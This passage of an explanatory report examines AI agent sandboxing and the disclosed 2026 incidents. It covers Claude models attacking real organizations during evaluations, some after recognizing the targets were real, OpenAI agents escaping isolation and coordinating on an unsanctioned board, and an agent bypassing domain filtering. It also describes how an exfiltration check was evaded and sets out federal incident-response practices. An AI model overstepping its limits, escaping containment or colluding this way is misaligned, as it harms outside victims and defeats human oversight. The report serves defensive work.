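- A restrictive sandbox alone produced no observed harm from the attacks. It also blocked legitimate uploads, and agents completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in a larger one.
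- Adding a gate and a service outside the sandbox that sent approved requests made the legitimate uploads work again. It also delivered secrets, because the gate approved the destination without checking the content.
- A further check refused any upload that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. All the harmless runs succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

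In a separate test of 12 runs, the researchers allowed only one exact form of the report. This blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports that were formatted differently. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted both reports and still blocked the attacks, but it was tested in only four runs.

Adding a layer can therefore reopen a route that another layer had closed. The sandbox was secure by itself because it had no network access, and the new service restored that access with a weaker check. The payroll contractor should look for the same problem whenever it adds a connector or another service that acts on the agent's behalf.

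For the overtime task, it would be sensible to protect the salary files with file permissions and use the proxy to limit where the agent can connect. If the agent can send email, a gate could hold messages to employees until a developer approves them. The prompt would explain the purpose of the work, what to do when something seems wrong, and which limits the environment enforces. In keeping with NIST's tenet of policy separation, no access decision would depend on the prompt.

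The contractor also has to keep the prompt and the enforced policy consistent. If someone removes a website from the allowlist but leaves it in the prompt, the agent will keep trying to use it. The simplest solution is to generate the prompt's list of websites from the allowlist.

### Would telling the agent lower the cost?

Boundary-Bench can't show whether the limits would have had smaller drawbacks if agents had been told about them, because none of its agents knew. The system prompts in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* didn't mention the controls either. In *The Verifier Tax* and *NOMOS*, every agent had the policy, whether or not it was enforced. None of these experiments keeps the security limits the same and changes only whether the agent knows about them.

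Some of Boundary-Bench's results suggest that the savings would be modest. On the two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues ran 100 times at *control* and 100 times at *NIST-derived high*, workarounds almost always caused the higher cost. An agent that knew about the limits would still have to build its tools from source code. On `mcmc-sampling-stan`, a warning about the blocked archive would have saved a few requests, but the agents eventually found the package elsewhere and failed for another reason. More specific advice on where to find permitted packages and how to make installed software available to other programs might have helped more.

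Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran the missing kind of comparison for a different limit, a cap on the tokens agents could use to repair faulty programs. The cap allowed roughly two attempts. The researchers varied whether they enforced it and whether they told the agent about it. They also tested an unrelated sentence, which described the task as one of a batch of evaluations, because any extra sentence in a prompt might affect a model. Each condition had 544 runs with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B.

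| Cap enforced? | Extra sentence in the prompt | Programs repaired | Tokens per repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | States the cap | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | States the cap | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap reduced success by 20 points. With the cap enforced, success rose by 4.4 points when the agent was told about the cap and by 7.2 when it was given the unrelated sentence instead. The information about the cap therefore had no measurable benefit. Success was 2.8 points lower than with the unrelated sentence, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. A running count of the remaining tokens didn't help either, though Nabi and colleagues tested that on fewer runs.

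This result may not apply to security limits. A model can't easily count its own tokens, so it has little use for a number like 1,532, and with only two attempts there is not much to plan. The run also ends when the budget runs out, whereas an agent blocked from a website can continue, and if it knows which website is blocked, it can immediately choose another. Nabi and colleagues make a similar point about step limits, which an agent can count and might therefore use better.

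Comparison with an unrelated sentence would still be useful when repeating the test with security limits. Without it, the researchers would have credited the budget announcement with a benefit that almost any sentence might have produced.

Such a test on Boundary-Bench would be fairly cheap with a small model. In the original experiment, three passes through all 89 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna at *NIST-derived high* cost about $46. Two new conditions, one with a description of the limits and one with an unrelated text of the same length, would cost roughly $92 at similar spending. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with a more capable model, which may make better use of the information.

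## What the incidents of 2026 show about agent boundaries

Boundary-Bench measured how much limits hindered agents that nobody was attacking, after probes had confirmed that the limits worked. Some of the evidence on whether limits hold in practice comes from incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. An incident is informative about external enforcement only if a boundary was in place. For example, an agent that reaches the internet shows a failure of enforcement only if it got past a running firewall.

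### An open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a fictional network to find secret information.

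Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment, and the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic searched its records in July.

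| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 outside systems that ran a harmful software package it had published, and further systems at a security company that owned one of the 15 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
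| An internal research model (one run) | One company's web application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These incidents are evidence about configuration and don't count against external enforcement, because the network boundary was missing. A single request to an outside website from the test machine, like those in Boundary-Bench's pre-flight probes, would have revealed the problem. Anthropic lists validating every internet path and monitoring the logs in real time among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The boundary between the two companies also seems to have lacked a clear owner, which Koch's method would have required.

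The prompt didn't forbid attacks on real systems, so the incidents don't show that Claude broke a stated rule. The prompt did describe the environment falsely, and the models used that description to explain away evidence against it. Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged the environment.

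A false statement about a limit may therefore be worse than no statement. If the payroll contractor tells its agent that it is working on a copy of the salary database, but someone has connected it to the live one, the agent might delete records it would otherwise have left alone. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not reported testing it.

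Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, which fits the four Opus 4.7 runs less well than the others. In all four, the model recognized that it was attacking a real system, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

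It is encouraging that the research model stopped, but the contractor couldn't rely on that behavior as a safeguard. The three models each faced a different situation and responded differently, and even the one that stopped had already broken into a company's application.

### Boundaries that were in place and failed

Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had announced on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's production systems. The models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability (Fortune, 2026).

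This time a boundary existed, so the attack is evidence against external enforcement. External limits work only while the software enforcing them has no flaw that the agent can find. Pre-flight probes would probably not have helped, because they test only known ways around a limit. An organization also cannot install a patch for a vulnerability that nobody has reported.

The isolation between the agents also failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

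A boundary has to be stronger when it contains many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. A company that runs one agent might accept that risk. With 1,200 agents working independently, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If the agents can share what they find, one agent's escape may let the others out too.

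The attack supports adding a second boundary that doesn't depend on the same software as the first, such as a proxy on a separate machine. Instructions are a poor substitute for technical boundaries, because an agent that searches for a way out might also ignore instructions.

A smaller failure followed on September 20. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the filtering of domain lookups and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Because a filter was in place, this also counts as a failure of enforcement. But domain filtering is a narrower limit than Boundary-Bench's combination of proxy and firewall, so the case is mainly a reason not to rely on domain filtering alone.

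### How far the disclosed cases generalize

Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting how many runs it covered. It found six affected runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which agents attack outsiders when a boundary is missing, because four of the six runs used a single scenario in which a fictional company happened to have the same name as a real website. With a different name, there might have been only two affected runs.

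Most incident counts don't include the total number of runs, so nobody can use them to calculate the risk of an incident. For example, TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and over 80 when it adds other documented cases. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

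The sample is also selective, because a company has to look for incidents before it can disclose them. Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's announcement, and other companies may not have looked as thoroughly. Victims don't reliably detect incidents either. Of the three organizations in Anthropic's report, the two it had reached had not detected the intrusion. TechRadar also reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

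There were therefore probably more incidents than were disclosed, though they could still be a tiny share of all agent runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but says they show the risk is no longer hypothetical, and the July cases support little more than that.

The test conditions were also far from ordinary use. Anthropic had told its models to break into something, and it ran them without the filters and monitoring in its public products, which it says would have blocked the behavior. The payroll agent has those safeguards and has been asked to fix overtime rounding, so these tests are not a sound basis for estimating the contractor's risk of a breakout. They are much more relevant to its risk of configuration mistakes, because the contractor could just as easily leave a connection open by accident, whatever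 task it gives the agent.

### The October 2026 key practices

The US government responded to this kind of incident on October 16 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

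The agencies link their advice to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is more general than SP 800-53, so a security officer has to find the matching SP 800-53 controls. The second column of the table lists the closest ones.

| Advice | Closest controls in SP 800-53 | Relevance to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to what the task needs | AC-6 | Reduces what an agent can do after it gets past one boundary |
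| Use a strict network allowlist where possible, and route required traffic through a monitored gateway | SC-7(5), SC-7(8) | Could have closed the open connection in Anthropic's tests |
| Use single-use infrastructure where possible | SI-14, on non-persistence | Removes anything an agent leaves behind for a later run |
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | AC-4 | OpenAI's agents used a board that nobody had sanctioned |
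| Build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly | IR-4(5), on automatically disabling a system | Limits the damage while people investigate |
| Validate containment before restarting | SI-6 | Finds limits that are missing or no longer work |

According to National Law Review, operators should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents, then revoke the credentials that the affected agent accessed and rebuild the environment. Pausing similar agents makes sense because copies of one model are likely to find the same gap. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that shutdown policies should also cover monitors that stop working or are tampered with. A system with such a policy would fail closed, since an agent that disabled its monitor would trigger its own shutdown.

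Before a restart, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. If the payroll agent had leaked a salary file through the package index, the contractor could repeat the upload with invented salaries and see whether the new rule blocked it.

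Recovery is harder when the incident happens during training, as it did on September 20. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so a model that completes its task by getting around a filter may learn to get around it again. National Law Review reports that the agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behavior nor make it harder to detect later.

Anthropic's connection was open before the first incident, so validation before a restart would have come too late. The agencies also advise testing control measures before deploying them and starting a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The contractor should therefore run the same checks before the agent's first task.

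NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators set technical limits on their agents and also tell them the scope of the task and any restrictions. Anthropic's prompt did not include either the scope or the restrictions. The agencies don't specify what belongs on a strict allowlist.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the intended task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

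An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection and the actions of a model that someone deliberately built with a backdoor. NIST, NSA and CISA treat both as instructed.

If the payroll agent can't work out why a test fails and posts the old salary files to a public forum to ask for help, this is probably a control incident, because nobody told it to post them. If the agent instead reads a bug report with a hidden instruction to post the files and obeys, the leak is not a control incident, even though the employees suffer the same harm.

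The contractor would prevent both leaks with file permissions and an allowlist, so the cause matters more after a leak has happened. If an attacker caused it, the contractor has to find the malicious text and whoever planted it. If the agent acted on its own, other agents running the same model may do the same. The contractor can't tell which happened until someone has reviewed everything the agent read, so it needs those records in either case.

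A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident in that it is defined by its source, an AI system, rather than by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without authorization. A control incident can also involve no intrusion, such as when an agent makes an unauthorized payment.

Anthropic's incidents are a borderline case. The prompt told Claude to attack but didn't limit where, and Anthropic considers attacking an external system consistent with the task. But everyone involved meant the exercise to stay inside the simulation. Since the agencies count implicit policies, the incidents probably qualify.

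### Laboratories, deployers and outside victims

The TechRadar article objects that the key practices serve the companies that train agents better than they serve anyone those agents harm. None of the known outside victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices also exclude prompt injection, a threat that ordinary deployers face every day. The agencies' list of layers to monitor (the model, harness, host and network) omits identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

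The author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells cloud security. Several of the article's recommendations concern monitoring cloud accounts and keeping their logs, so Mitiga would benefit if companies followed them. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check it.

The agencies' stated scope partly answers this. They wrote primarily for organizations that train or evaluate agents, and say only that the practices may also apply to deployers. The article quotes the line about deployers, then claims that the document names laboratories as its only audience. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA's more specific description of the intended systems as "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". NIST had also planned this as one of several documents. MeriTalk reports that other guidance would cover attacks on AI systems, including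 incidents that involve autonomous agents.

The practices treat outside victims mainly as people to notify. A laboratory should inform anyone whose systems its agent compromised, even if they were not the agent's final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. This helps victims after the fact, but it gives a company no guidance on protecting itself from somebody else's agent.

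The objection about identity is the strongest, and NIST's own workshop supports it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services, and they wanted more attention to revoking credentials. If the payroll agent misused its repository token, for example, the contractor would have to stop the agent and also cancel the token, because any other program holding the token could keep using it.

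TechRadar's advice to store logs where the agent can't change them, and to keep them for longer than the typical 90 days, is also sound for a deployer. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of what the model did, but the contractor's repository server still logs every request it receives. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies, so a contractor that deletes its logs after 90 days could learn of a leak after the evidence is gone.
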